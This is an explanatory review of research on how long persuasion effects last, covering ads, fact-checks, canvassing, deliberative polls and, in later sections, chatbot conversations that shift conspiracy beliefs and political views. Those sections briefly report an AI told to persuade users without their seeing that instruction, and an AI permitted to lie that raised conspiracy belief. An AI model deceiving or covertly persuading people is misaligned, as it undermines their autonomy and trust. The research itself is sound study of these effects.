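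The full conversation increased support for policies that help immigrants by 0.11 standard deviations after about a week, 0.06 after a month and 0.08 after three to six months. It reduced prejudice by 0.07, 0.07 and 0.05 standard deviations at the same points. These effects are small, partly because the averages include people who ended the conversation almost immediately, but they lasted through an election campaign in which President Trump repeatedly warned voters about a caravan of migrants. The version with arguments alone had no detectable effect.

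It is unclear whether the stories worked by making people reflect. Canvassers encouraged voters to draw their own conclusions and state them aloud, but Kalla and Broockman chose stories partly because earlier research suggested that people argue with them less and listen less critically. Listening less critically can help someone consider an unwelcome point fairly, but it can also lead her to accept a bad one without scrutiny, and a follow-up survey can't show which happened.

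Their second experiment makes the role of the voter's own reflection still less clear. Canvassers reached 1,858 people, some of whom watched and discussed a video of a transgender woman's experience, usually without telling a story of their own. The reduction in prejudice was 0.10 standard deviations after a week and 0.07 after a month. When voters and canvassers also exchanged stories, it was 0.09 both times. The difference is too small and uncertain to show that telling one's own story helped. Kalla and Broockman later separated several kinds of storytelling in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023) and found support for "perspective-getting", which means hearing about someone else's experience.

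A third experiment used telephone calls averaging under seven minutes and reached 2,637 people. The effect on prejudice was 0.05 after a week and 0.06 after a month. In the second and third experiments, participants watched an opposing ad halfway through the follow-up surveys. The effects were about the same afterwards, so the changes were somewhat resistant to opposing messages as well as persistent.

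### Did the more reflective changes last longer?

Putting the results side by side seems to favour the interventions that gave people more to think about:

| Intervention | First measured effect | Last follow-up | Share kept | Shape of decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV ads, Texas | 4.73 points, week of airing | 1 week later | None | Fast loss to zero |
| TV ads, presidential race | 0.5 points for a 2-to-1 lead, same day | 42 days | 5–10% | Fast loss, then a slow fade |
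| Opinion pieces, online sample | 0.52 SD, immediately | 30 days | About 50% | Loss to a floor |
| Election fact-checks | About 10 points, immediately | Over 2 weeks | 34%, not distinguishable from zero | Unclear |
| COVID-19 fact-checks | More accurate beliefs, immediately | Within weeks | None measurable | Fast loss to zero |
| Immigration canvassing | 0.11 SD, after about a week | 3–6 months | 73% of the one-week effect | Little further loss |

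(SD stands for standard deviations. The canvassing figures are for policy views.)

The canvassing figure is the highest, but it is not a normal retention ratio. Nobody measured the effect on the day of the conversation, so the figure misses any fading in the first few days, before the first survey. If Coppock, Ekins and Kirby had first measured the effect of their opinion pieces after ten days, nearly all of it would have appeared to last until day thirty. The articles had a larger effect after a month, roughly 0.26 standard deviations compared with 0.06 for canvassing. That comparison is also unfair, because the online participants were paid and had agreed to read something, while the voters had merely answered the door.

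Topic seems to matter at least as much as the type of intervention. The effects of ads faded at different speeds in presidential and lower-level races, and the effect of one election fact-check lasted almost in full while the effects of five others did not. Differences in how much thought each format prompts can't easily explain this, because the messages being compared shared a format. Voters may also have heard more about some topics than others after the experiment.

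The amount of exposure differs too. A canvasser who spends eleven minutes with someone can explain more than an ad, and a longer conversation is easier to remember whether or not it leads to reflection. The shorter conversation about immigration can't serve as a comparison because it had no detectable initial effect whose decay could be measured.

The closest to a fair comparison between an ad and canvassing comes from a study in Miami, which measured both with the same voters, topic and question. Six weeks after the conversations, everyone watched an attack ad, and support for a law protecting transgender people fell. At three months the fall had disappeared, and voters who had had the full conversation still supported the law more than the control group did, by 0.30 points on a scale from −3 to 3. This is modest evidence that the conversation's effect lasted longer than the ad's. It doesn't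 show whether the reason was reflection, the length of the conversation or the presence of a friendly stranger. Because everyone saw an ad, there is also no control group to show what would have happened without one.

It is reasonable to expect a single message to lose half of its immediately measured effect within about ten days, and it would not be surprising if the whole effect disappeared within a few weeks. The conspiracy believers who talked to an AI are an exception, because their views showed no measurable rebound two months later. The voters who attended a deliberative weekend fit the usual pattern, since they had largely moved back to their earlier views after ten months.

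## Do opinions changed by organised deliberation last?

The voters who had largely moved back to their earlier views after ten months had attended a deliberative poll. There, organisers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced information and time to discuss it, and then survey them again. James Fishkin of Stanford University developed the method and, according to The Gazette, held the first such poll in Britain in 1994, on crime. Few other settings give people as much help in weighing reasons, so if reflection makes opinions last, deliberative polls should produce unusually durable changes.

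### How a deliberative poll works

Organisers want to know what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes the procedure. An advisory committee whose members hold differing political views checks that the briefing materials give a fair case for and against each proposal. Participants discuss the proposals in small groups, with moderators who don't share their opinions. The groups then put questions to panels of experts who disagree. At the end, participants privately fill in the same questionnaire as at the start.

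Fishkin and colleagues treat these final answers as considered judgments. They expect people who must justify their views to others to care more about accuracy and less about defending their party. The groups never vote or try to reach agreement, which reduces the pressure to follow the majority. At the 2019 event, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group.

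Organised deliberation creates good conditions for weighing reasons, but that doesn't show that people weighed them. When researchers tested the parts of earlier deliberative polls separately, people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Discussion therefore seems to cause most of the change, but it exposes people to new arguments and to the approval of new acquaintances at the same time.

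### America in One Room

In September 2019, 523 registered voters completed a deliberative poll called America in One Room in Dallas. They discussed 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy, in groups of about 13 that stayed together all weekend. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions without attending.

Participants rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 proposals as extremely polarised. On each, at least 15% of Democrats had started at one end of the scale and at least 15% of Republicans at the other, and most party members who took a side were on the same side as their own party's extreme members. By the end of the weekend, the two parties' average positions had moved closer together on 20 of the 26.

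Some changes were large. Republican support for reducing the number of refugees fell from 65% to 34%. Participants also turned against several expensive economic programmes. Participedia's *America in One Room* (2022) reports that the average rating for a government-funded bond for every newborn fell from 5.08 to 2.46, with the steepest fall among Democrats.

To follow opinions over time, Fishkin and colleagues calculated a policy-based score, which is a person's average answer on the 26 polarised proposals. They reversed the scale where necessary, so that 0 is always the most liberal position and 10 the most conservative. These are the participants' average scores:

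| Issue | Before | End of weekend | Ten months later | Share of change left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 | About 30% |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 | About 15% |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 | About 15% |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 | Over 90% |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 | None |
| All 26 proposals | 4.14 | 3.87 | 4.05 | About 33% |

The last column overstates the weekend's effect because it ignores changes in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues found that these changes account for the remaining overall difference. *The Lasting Effects of Deliberation on Civic Engagement*, a summary from CDDRL, the Stanford centre that houses Fishkin's research group, instead describes the remaining differences as small but still significant compared with the control group. Although the two accounts conflict, both indicate that little of the effect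 remained.

The overall score understates the immediate effect, because a move to the right on the economy partly cancelled moves to the left on other issues. It also hides differences between issues. The small change on health care was almost intact after ten months, while views on the environment had moved back slightly past their starting point. Participants discussed both issues in the same groups on the same weekend, so the format of the event can't explain the difference. The third survey took place in July 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, which could have affected opinions on health care whether or not people had attended the Dallas event.

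### Political engagement and votes

Although the changes in policy opinions faded, other effects seemed to last. Ten months after the event, participants were more likely than the control group to follow the presidential campaign closely and to think their political opinions were worth listening to. More of them also knew which party controlled each house of Congress. This knowledge had not increased by the end of the weekend, so participants presumably learned it later on their own.

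In October 2020, a year after the event, Joe Biden led Donald Trump in voting intention by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening" that made participants more engaged and more likely to vote according to their policy views.

Part of the gap may come from who was in each group. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, randomly divided a sample of registered voters in two. Participedia reports that 2,741 people in one half completed the first questionnaire, and that the organisers drew the 526 who attended from those willing to take part. The control group came from the other half and did not have to be willing to spend a weekend in Dallas discussing politics, so the groups that Fishkin and colleagues compared were not random.

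The control group also lost more people. It shrank from 1,101 to 844 between the first and second surveys, whereas only three of those who attended failed to finish. By October 2020, 463 participants and 710 controls remained.

At the start, the controls were 0.33 points more conservative than the participants on the policy-based score, which is more than the 0.27 points participants moved over the weekend. The controls were also less educated on average. Fishkin and colleagues show that these differences stayed about the same in later surveys, so people dropping out between surveys are unlikely to have created the voting gap. The gap could still have existed from the beginning.

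They partly addressed this by using the control group to predict people's votes from their pre-event characteristics, including party, policy views and opinions of Trump and Biden. Participants with policy scores between 3 and 5 still favoured Biden more than the model predicted. This suggests that attending had some effect, but the model can't adjust for unmeasured traits that made people willing to attend.

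Biden's support was about 15 points higher among participants than among controls (59.5% against 44.6%), but the changes in policy views explain only a little of that gap. Fishkin and colleagues estimate that the leftward shift over the weekend raised the probability of intending to vote for him by about 2 points, or 6 points among people with middling policy scores. How closely people followed the campaign, how confident they were in their own opinions and how much they knew about politics helped explain whether they intended to vote at all, but not whether they intended to vote for Biden.

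Participants' new interest in politics could last longer than the opinions they formed while developing it. That interest could even help undo those opinions, if it led participants to follow the campaign more closely, encounter new arguments and reconsider.

### Later deliberative polls

A later event on democratic reform produced changes that lasted better, at least for three months. NORC's *America in One Room* dates it to 2023 and puts the number of participants at 582. They met in online video discussions. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *America in One Room* reports the percentage who held each of these views:

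| View | Before | After deliberation | Three months later | Share of change left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore voting rights to people with felony convictions after prison | 50% | 65% | 58% | 53% |
| Oppose letting parties challenge voters and ballots | 49% | 72% | 59% | 43% |
| Use ranked-choice voting in congressional primaries | 44% | 53% | 49% | 56% |
| Audit a random sample of ballots | 57% | 64% | 64% | 100% |
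| Have non-partisan chief election officials | 49% | 54% | 54% | 100% |

The largest changes lost roughly half their size, while two smaller ones lasted in full. As in the 2019 table, the last column does not subtract changes in the control group. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab also lists only policy changes that still differed significantly from the control group's after three months. Changes that disappeared would not be on the list, so its average overstates how much of the opinion change lasted.

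The share of participants who thought their political opinions were worth listening to rose from 65% to 75%, and was still 74% three months later. At the 2019 event, people's confidence in their own opinions also lasted longer than most of the changes in those opinions.

The largest of the later events, on climate and energy, took place online in 2021 with 962 participants and 661 controls. Software with AI features moderated the discussions, prompting quiet participants to speak and intervening when people were uncivil. According to *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025), participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. The researchers surveyed both groups again a year later, close to the 2022 midterm elections. For this stage, they hypothesised that participants would connect their policy priorities to their votes, which is a separate question from whether their opinions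 had lasted.

America in One Room: The Youth Vote brought together first-time voters in July 2024, 430 of them according to CDDRL. In *The Long-Term Effects of Deliberation Among First-Time Voters*, Siu describes "some persistent opinion changes" in surveys before and after that year's election, but gives no figures for their size or how much had faded.

### Does it matter if the opinions fade?

Fishkin and colleagues think that reversion does not undermine the judgments people reached while the issues were fresh. On this view, participants formed their opinions ten months later under worse conditions, so those opinions are a poor reason to reject the earlier ones. The organisers do accept that reversion is a problem for anyone who hopes such events will make society as a whole more deliberative.

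A juror who follows a trial closely might forget most of the evidence within a year and return to her first impression of the defendant. That would not make her verdict any less reasoned. If the participants in Dallas were like this juror, a change of opinion can come from reflection without lasting.

A critic of deliberative polls can argue that opinions people form among friendly strangers at a hotel, and lose when they get home, probably owed more to the setting than to reasons. A tourist might similarly decide to move to the coast on the last evening of his holiday and no longer want to a few days later. His decision probably owed more to the holiday than to any reasons for moving.

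Participants' feelings changed along with their opinions, which supports the critic. NORC reports that over the weekend Democrats' feelings towards Republicans became 13 points more positive, and Republicans' feelings towards Democrats 14 points. Fishkin and colleagues found that this goodwill faded in a similar way to the policy changes. One would expect this if people had changed their policy views because they liked their group, although a bitter election campaign could also have undone both.

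The direction of the changes is harder for the critic to explain. If participants had mainly wanted to get along, each party should have moved towards the other. But while Republicans became less keen to reduce the number of refugees, Democratic opposition to reducing it rose from 58% to 75%. A liberal mood at the event wouldn't explain the changes either, because participants moved left on immigration but right on the economy. Arguments probably caused at least some of the changes, including some that later faded.

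Participants' later votes are less reassuring. Fishkin and colleagues found that, compared with the control group, participants' votes were more closely tied to their policy views at ten months than to their views at the end of the weekend. They take this as a sign that people were increasingly voting on policy. It also means participants voted more in line with the opinions they had drifted back to than with their considered judgments. But the ten-month survey was much closer to the election, so it should predict votes better anyway.

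The organisers' argument also limits what they can claim when opinions do last. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab presents the lasting changes on democratic reform as an important finding about "thoughtful judgments". This is consistent with the argument if lasting matters only for the event's practical influence. But if lasting is also taken as evidence that the judgments were thoughtful, then by Bayes' theorem fading must be at least slight evidence that they were not.

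### Do participants know that they changed their minds?

Two Finnish deliberation events, one on nuclear power in 2006 with 135 participants and one on immigration in 2012 with 207, suggest that people often don't know when their opinions have changed. Someone who changed her opinion because she accepted a better argument might be expected to know. Both events had moderators, discussion rules and information packs. Afterwards, researchers asked participants whether their position had changed and compared the replies with their answers to policy questions before and after the event.

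Most participants said their position had not changed (78% at the nuclear event and 72% at the immigration event). Whether they reported a change was only weakly related to the number of questions on which they had switched sides (correlations of 0.19 and 0.24). The first correlation disappears when calculated with a rank-based method. People whose views had become more extreme were less likely to report a change (correlations of −0.32 and −0.20).

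Some of this may come from how people understood the question. A participant who already opposed nuclear power and now opposes it more strongly can reasonably say her position is the same. Survey answers are also noisy, so some of the recorded changes may not have been real. But even people who had switched sides on several questions often did not report a change.

A change of opinion can be reflective even if the person is unaware of it. A participant who keeps a running tally of the arguments may not remember where she started. She can't have endorsed a change she hasn't noticed, but a reflective change only has to be one she would endorse, and she might endorse this one if someone showed her both questionnaires.

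Opinions may also revert partly because some participants don't realise they have changed their minds. Such a participant sees no new position to defend when she gets home, and she could drift back to her old one without noticing.

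## How durable are drops in conspiracy belief after a conversation with a chatbot?

Costello, Pennycook and Rand measured a drop in conspiracy belief after a chat with an AI, and, unusually, the drop had not measurably shrunk two months later. The immediate drop has held up well in later work. The evidence that it lasts is weaker, because only one of the original article's two studies included a follow-up, and the closest later test found that part of the effect had faded after five weeks.

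### How the experiment worked

In Study 1, participants first rated 15 popular conspiracy theories. They then described a conspiracy theory they believed, whether or not it was one of the 15, and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each description into a short statement, which participants rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), with 50 meaning uncertain. Costello, Pennycook and Rand excluded anyone who rated their own theory below 50.

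They designed the procedure this way because two people who believe the same theory may rely on quite different evidence. A standard rebuttal can easily miss the evidence that matters to a particular believer.

The researchers randomly assigned 60% of the participants to discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo and 40% to have a similar chat about a neutral topic. Participants knew they were talking to an AI. The researchers gave the model each person's reasons and rating and instructed it to persuade that person that the theory was wrong. After three rounds of exchange, everyone rated the same statement again.

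Study 2 used nearly the same procedure but dropped the 15 ratings at the start, in case they had prompted people to name theories they didn't really hold. Costello, Pennycook and Rand corrected their data in September 2026. The sample sizes in this table are the corrected ones, but the effects are the original estimates from 2024:

| | Study 1 | Study 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected sample | 748 | 1,346 |
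| Original immediate effect | 16.8 points | 12.3 points |
| Original 95% confidence interval | 13.8 to 19.7 | 10.1 to 14.7 |
| Original fall in belief, treatment group | 21.4% | 19.4% |
| Original fall in belief, control group | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Follow-ups | 10 days and 2 months | None |

These are large effects for a chat of about eight minutes, but most people did not abandon their theory. In Study 1, 27.4% of the treatment group ended on the disbelieving side of the scale's midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. Many of the others in the treatment group were less sure than before.

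### What happened after two months

The claim that the drop lasted rests entirely on Study 1. Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked its participants the same questions again ten days and two months after the conversation. Both times, average belief had changed by less than one point since the conversation ended. The original confidence interval for this change at two months ran from −2.24 to 2.31 points, so a rebound of more than about 2.3 points is unlikely. If the control group's ratings were also steady, the retention ratio was probably at least 0.86.

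About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, and they may have been the ones who had gone back to their old beliefs. To check whether this could explain the result, Costello, Pennycook and Rand assumed that they had all returned to their initial rating. The effect was still 12.7 points (confidence interval 9.5 to 15.9), about three quarters of the immediate effect. If everyone who completed the follow-up had kept all of their change, the effect would have been about 14.4 points. The difference could mean that some of them had reverted a little, but it is well within the margin of error.

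### The expression of concern and the correction

In June 2026 the journal *Science* published an expression of concern about the article, a notice that alerts readers to possible problems while the journal investigates. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* describes two errors. The rules for screening participants differed between the article and the analysis code, and a mistake in merging files had added stray rows to the public data. Costello, Pennycook and Rand told the journal that a corrected analysis gave results with the same direction, statistical significance and substantive size as the original.

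Their corrected archive, *Data from: Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, followed in September. Its main analyses include 2,044 people who rated their theory both before and after the conversation, while the original article reported 2,190 believers. The archive's abstract still reports that belief fell by about 20% and that the drop remained two months later.

The correction affected Study 1 less than Study 2. The original percentages imply about 762 believers in Study 1, 14 more than in the corrected sample, and about 1,477 in Study 2, 131 more than in the corrected sample. The errors are therefore unlikely to have created the persistence result by adding many ineligible people, though the change in sample size doesn't show whether the remaining rows contain errors.

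The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students, an independent team, had also reproduced the findings in two experiments at Dartmouth College (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*). He gave no sample sizes or follow-up dates, so his account is better evidence for the immediate drop than for its durability.

### Antisemitic conspiracy theories after five weeks

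*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, is the closest later test of persistence. They recruited 1,224 Americans who endorsed at least one of six antisemitic conspiracy theories, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. Some participants discussed their belief with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which tried to talk them out of it. Others discussed working from home. A third group only read a statement that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory.

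Immediately after the conversations, belief had fallen 13.1 points more among participants who discussed their conspiracy theory than among those who discussed working from home, which is close to the effects in the 2024 article. Between 35 and 44 days later, 896 of the 1,224 participants completed a second survey. Rabb and colleagues report that 49% of the original effect remained.

The treatment group's ratings make the effect look more durable than this. Average belief in that group was 82.3 before the conversation, 67.4 straight after it and 70.3 at the follow-up, so 80% of the drop remained. Rabb and colleagues explain that most of the effect's fading came from the control group, whose belief fell without any debunking. Everyone had qualified by giving a theory a high rating. Some had probably rated it higher than they usually would, and would give a more typical answer the next time.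 The treatment group would presumably have drifted down in the same way even without the conversation, so the AI didn't cause all of the drop in its rating.

Rabb and colleagues' figure of 49%, however, reflects how well each person's immediate change predicted their change at the follow-up, and is not a retention ratio. A result of 1 would mean that the immediate changes had lasted in full, and 0 that they had disappeared. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) use the same method in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* and caution that it measures the persistence of change from any source, not only from the treatment. Some of the immediate change may come from careless answers and wouldn't last, which could make the effect of the conversation look less durable than it was.

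The conversation also made people who had disliked Jews feel warmer towards them, by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. By the same method, 53% of this effect remained at the follow-up. When Rabb and colleagues simply compared the groups' ratings at that point, they still found a significant effect on conspiracy beliefs but not on feelings towards Jews. Only 266 people had started with unfavourable feelings, so a modest lasting effect would have been hard to detect.

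### Election fraud and assassinations

In *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans' Beliefs in Election Integrity*, Stagnaro, Amsalem and colleagues tested a much longer intervention. In the four days before the 2024 presidential election, 871 conservative Republicans worked through about 24 short lessons. One group learned how elections are run and about false claims of fraud by both parties, while the other learned about the branches of government. An AI tutor could explain the material but did not debate participants' beliefs. Participants had an incentive to learn the facts but not to change their minds.

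On a 100-point scale, confidence in American elections rose 9.6 points more in the election group than in the other group. Among people who started out distrustful, the difference was 14.7 points. Stagnaro and colleagues report that the effects persisted two weeks later. By then Donald Trump had won, which gave Republicans in both groups a new reason to trust the count. His victory can't explain why the groups still differed, but it meant participants weren't hearing from their own side that the latest election had been stolen. Half the effect of a newspaper opinion piece remained after a month, so two weeks is also too short to show that this effect is more durable.

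Costello, Rabb and colleagues tested whether an AI could debunk theories about events so recent that little was known about them. They ran one experiment within days of the attempt to assassinate Trump in July 2024 (472 people) and another after the murder of the political activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025 (1,042 people). People's belief in their own theories fell by about 7 points more than in a group that discussed an unrelated topic, which is roughly half the drop for the older theories.

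In the follow-ups, Costello, Rabb and colleagues measured what participants believed about a later event, rather than asking about the original theory again. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a second man was caught apparently planning to kill him. People who had been through the debunking had about half the odds of thinking that only a select few would ever know the truth. An earlier version of the paper, which covered only the Trump experiment, presented this result as a clear success.

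The Kirk experiment was less encouraging. About a month after their conversations, 872 participants answered questions about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan. Those who had discussed the Kirk murder with the AI were not significantly less inclined to believe conspiracy theories about the shooting (a difference of 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −3.3 to 2.4). They scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as the belief that hidden groups control world events, but this difference was only just statistically significant. There was also some evidence that whether people returned depended on which group they had been in.

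Researchers could learn something about reflection from this kind of spillover. A person who had learned to judge evidence more carefully should also be more sceptical of other conspiracy theories, whereas someone who had only learned some facts about one gunman would have no reason to be. The results so far are too mixed to show that many people became more careful about evidence in general.

### Did specific evidence make the change last?

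Costello, Pennycook and Rand think the conversations worked because the AI answered the particular evidence each person had given. This could also explain why the drop lasted. If one detail about the collapse convinced someone that the World Trade Center was demolished, she may find it hard to return to the theory once she has an ordinary explanation for that detail.

If this is right, a conversation without facts should do little to reduce belief, and there is good evidence for that. *Just the facts* (Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested eight versions of the conversation on 1,297 people. Rabb and colleagues summarise it as finding that factual content is the main cause of the effect. In Rabb and colleagues' own experiment, telling people that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory lowered it by only about 4 points. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026)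 similarly found that AI fact-checking reduced Republicans' belief in election fraud more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Tailoring the conversation to people's values worked about as well as tailoring it to their information.

The facts probably have to be relevant to the individual. Costello, Rabb and colleagues gave some participants a fixed list of what was known about each assassination, which reduced belief by only about 1 point. Stasielowicz's *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs*, a meta-analysis of 56 samples, covers other ways of reducing such beliefs. Stasielowicz found that challenging a theory's specific details worked better than encouraging general scepticism, according to PsyPost's *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work best*.

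These results measure how far belief falls, and what causes a drop may not be what makes it last. The explanation also predicts that a drop caused by facts will outlast an equally large drop caused by something else, such as rapport with the AI. Testing this would require following up with participants after two kinds of conversation that reduce belief by the same amount, only one of which contains evidence. None of these experiments made that comparison.

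Specific evidence may not be enough to make the change last. Fact-checks about COVID-19 also gave people specific evidence, but their effects disappeared within weeks. Rabb and colleagues used almost the same kind of conversation as the 2024 experiment, but found that some of the effect had faded after five weeks. In Sheen's experiment on kidney sales, how accurately people recalled an argument was unrelated to how much their opinions had changed.

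### Did nobody argue back?

People may also have kept their new view because they seldom heard the old one defended. Someone who becomes less sure that the moon landing was staged could easily go two months without hearing another argument that it was. The voters who attended the deliberative weekend in Dallas, by contrast, returned home during a presidential campaign.

If this explanation is right, doubts about old, dormant theories should last longer than doubts about theories that politicians or friends are still promoting. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that the immediate drop in belief did not differ significantly by topic. It was 10.6 points for theories about fraud in the 2020 election and 11.8 points for theories about COVID-19. To test the explanation, they would need to compare topics again at two months, with enough people for each topic to detect a difference in how much the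 drop fades.

The results on antisemitic theories offer little support for the idea that belief returns when a theory keeps circulating. These theories still circulate widely, but the treatment group regained only 2.9 of the 14.9 points of belief it had lost, and most of the apparent fading of the effect came from changes in the control group. Participants may not have encountered much antisemitic material in five weeks, though, and Rabb and colleagues did not measure their exposure.

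A direct test would randomly assign some participants to watch a video promoting their old theory between the conversation and the follow-up. If their belief rebounded while everyone else's stayed low, a large part of the reason for the lasting drop would be that the other participants had seen little that promoted the theory. Kalla and Broockman ran a similar test with an opposing ad in their canvassing experiments and found that the effects of the conversations persisted.

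### Were the beliefs weakly held?

Perhaps the theories were never very important to the people who named them. When a researcher asked for a conspiracy theory, some participants may have offered one they found plausible but rarely thought about. They would have had little reason to defend it during the conversation or return to it later. If so, the drop should be larger and more durable among people for whom the theory mattered least.

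This prediction is correct about the immediate drop. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found a smaller effect among people who considered their theory important to their worldview. Belief still fell by 5.8 points among those who gave the maximum importance rating, but the confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 11.4, so the true effect could be tiny. Rabb and colleagues also found a weaker effect in the quarter of participants who believed the antisemitic theories most strongly overall. Hopkins and colleagues found the opposite for election fraud, where the strongest election deniers changed most. People who start near the top of a scale have more room to fall, which may explain some of that difference.

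Weak attachment therefore explains at most part of the immediate effect. To test whether it explains the persistence, researchers would have to compare how much of the initial drop remained after two months in committed and casual believers. The comparison would include few committed believers, and their smaller initial drop would make the estimate of how much remained very imprecise.

Even strong believers may hold their theory for reasons that few other people share. Rabb and colleagues sorted the claims their participants made in support of the "Great Replacement", the theory that Jews are organising the replacement of white Christians. They found that 60% of these claims were each made by only one participant. If an AI refutes a reason that only one person holds, her friends are unlikely to bring it up again. People with unusual reasons should therefore keep more of their change in belief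 than people who repeat a popular argument. This prediction is untested, but researchers could check it with the descriptions that participants have already written.

### Reflection or durable belief change?

The experiments show that a short conversation can change belief for at least a month or two. They also make it likely that many people responded to reasons, which would meet the causal part of the definition of reflective change. The best evidence for this comes from comparing people's beliefs immediately after different versions of the conversation. The follow-ups add little, because nobody knows how long a drop caused by rapport or pressure would have lasted.

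In the 2024 experiments, people who trusted generative AI or institutions more also changed their beliefs more, but belief still fell by an estimated 7 to 14 points among people with minimal trust in AI. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the effect was about the same when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. This rules out a special faith in machines as the explanation, but people may also defer to human experts. If participants accepted the AI's facts because it sounded authoritative, their own reasoning only partly explains the change.

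Participants had to defer to the AI to some extent, because nobody can check dozens of claims in eight minutes. Scimex reports in *EXPERT REACTION* that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the evaluated AI claims as true and none as false. But participants had no way of knowing this at the time, and Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found that an AI permitted to lie could also substantially raise belief in conspiracy theories.

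It is also unclear how much people thought during the conversations. The researchers later opened a version of their chatbot to the public, and *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined the resulting conversations. The chatbot's instructions were to persuade people, but also to help them "reflect on, and change, their beliefs". Most of its messages were over 400 words long, while most of the replies were under 50, and many were little more than "ok" or "I agree". About 61% of these users became less certain of their theory and 17% became more certain. They were mostly highly educated volunteers, many of whom may only have been trying out the chatbot, so paid participants in an experiment may have engaged more seriously. People can also think carefully about a long message and type very little in reply.

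The definition of reflective change also requires that people would endorse the change if they knew how it came about. Participants in the 2024 experiment knew they were talking to an AI, but they were not shown its instructions to "very effectively persuade" them. Some would probably not mind learning of these instructions, because they would still find the AI's evidence convincing. Others might feel manipulated and want to hear the best case for their old theory before deciding what to believe. Both groups could have given the same ratings at ten days and two months.

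## Do other opinions changed by AI last, whichever way they are pushed?

Most people who came to doubt a conspiracy theory after talking to an AI still doubted it two months later. Changes in political opinion after such conversations seem to fade faster, although a small part can last for most of a year. In an experiment on moral views, two chatbots moved people in opposite directions, and much of each change remained after two weeks.

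### Political opinions after a month

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports how much of GPT-4o's effect on participants remained a month after each of their two conversations. In the first, the AI argued for one of ten positions on British politics, and 36% of the effect remained. In the second, the position came from a much longer list, and 42% remained, so the result doesn't seem to depend on a few well-chosen issues. Both figures cover only people who answered both surveys, so the immediate and later effects were measured in the same people.

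Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned American voters to talk to an AI that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Immediately afterwards, the share intending to vote for Harris had risen by 2.1 percentage points among people who talked to the pro-Harris AI, and the share intending to vote for Trump had risen by 1.4 points among those who talked to the pro-Trump AI. About a third of the persuasive effect remained after more than a month.

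About half the effect of a newspaper opinion piece remained after 30 days, so the changes in political opinion from these conversations do not seem unusually durable.

### Five to ten months later

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up of AI persuasion. They did not tell participants whether the persuader arguing for a British policy position was an AI or a human. The human persuaders included ordinary survey participants, winners of a persuasion tournament, champion debaters and professional canvassers, and the best could win £1,000. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

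In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back, and 2,782 people rated the same positions again. For half of them, at least ten months had passed. These are the effects compared with the control group, in points on a 100-point scale:

| Persuader | Immediate effect | Effect after 5–10 months | 95% confidence interval | Retention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 | 0.14 |
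| Human | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 | 0.05 |

At the follow-up, only the AI's effect was still detectable. The AI was still more persuasive than the humans, by 1.5 points (confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4). Similar shares of the AI and human groups returned, and the AI's advantage remained after Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for differences in who came back. They had not preregistered a plan for the follow-up, but they analysed it with the statistical model they had preregistered for the immediate effects.

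If an effect shrank to 40% of its size every month, about 1% would remain after five months and almost nothing after ten. The AI's effect after five to ten months was larger than that, so the decay may slow over time, as it did for presidential campaign ads. However, the one-month and ten-month figures come from different experiments.

Hackenburg and colleagues also tested whether persuasion changed how much people gave to charity. They paid participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and the same choice, and neither effect was still detectable.

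A new donation is a different test from repeating an opinion, because someone might still believe that the charity does good work but feel that she has already given. So the effect's disappearance doesn't show that people no longer believed what the AI had convinced them of.

### Inattention and shallow thinking

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that inattentive answers or a wish to please the researchers do not easily explain an effect that lasts for months. A participant who agreed with her chat partner out of politeness has little reason to give the same answer ten months later, when she may not remember which side the partner took.

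This argument is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained, but it doesn't extend to the 11 points that disappeared. Some of those could have come from politeness, and some from real changes of mind that people later forgot or reconsidered.

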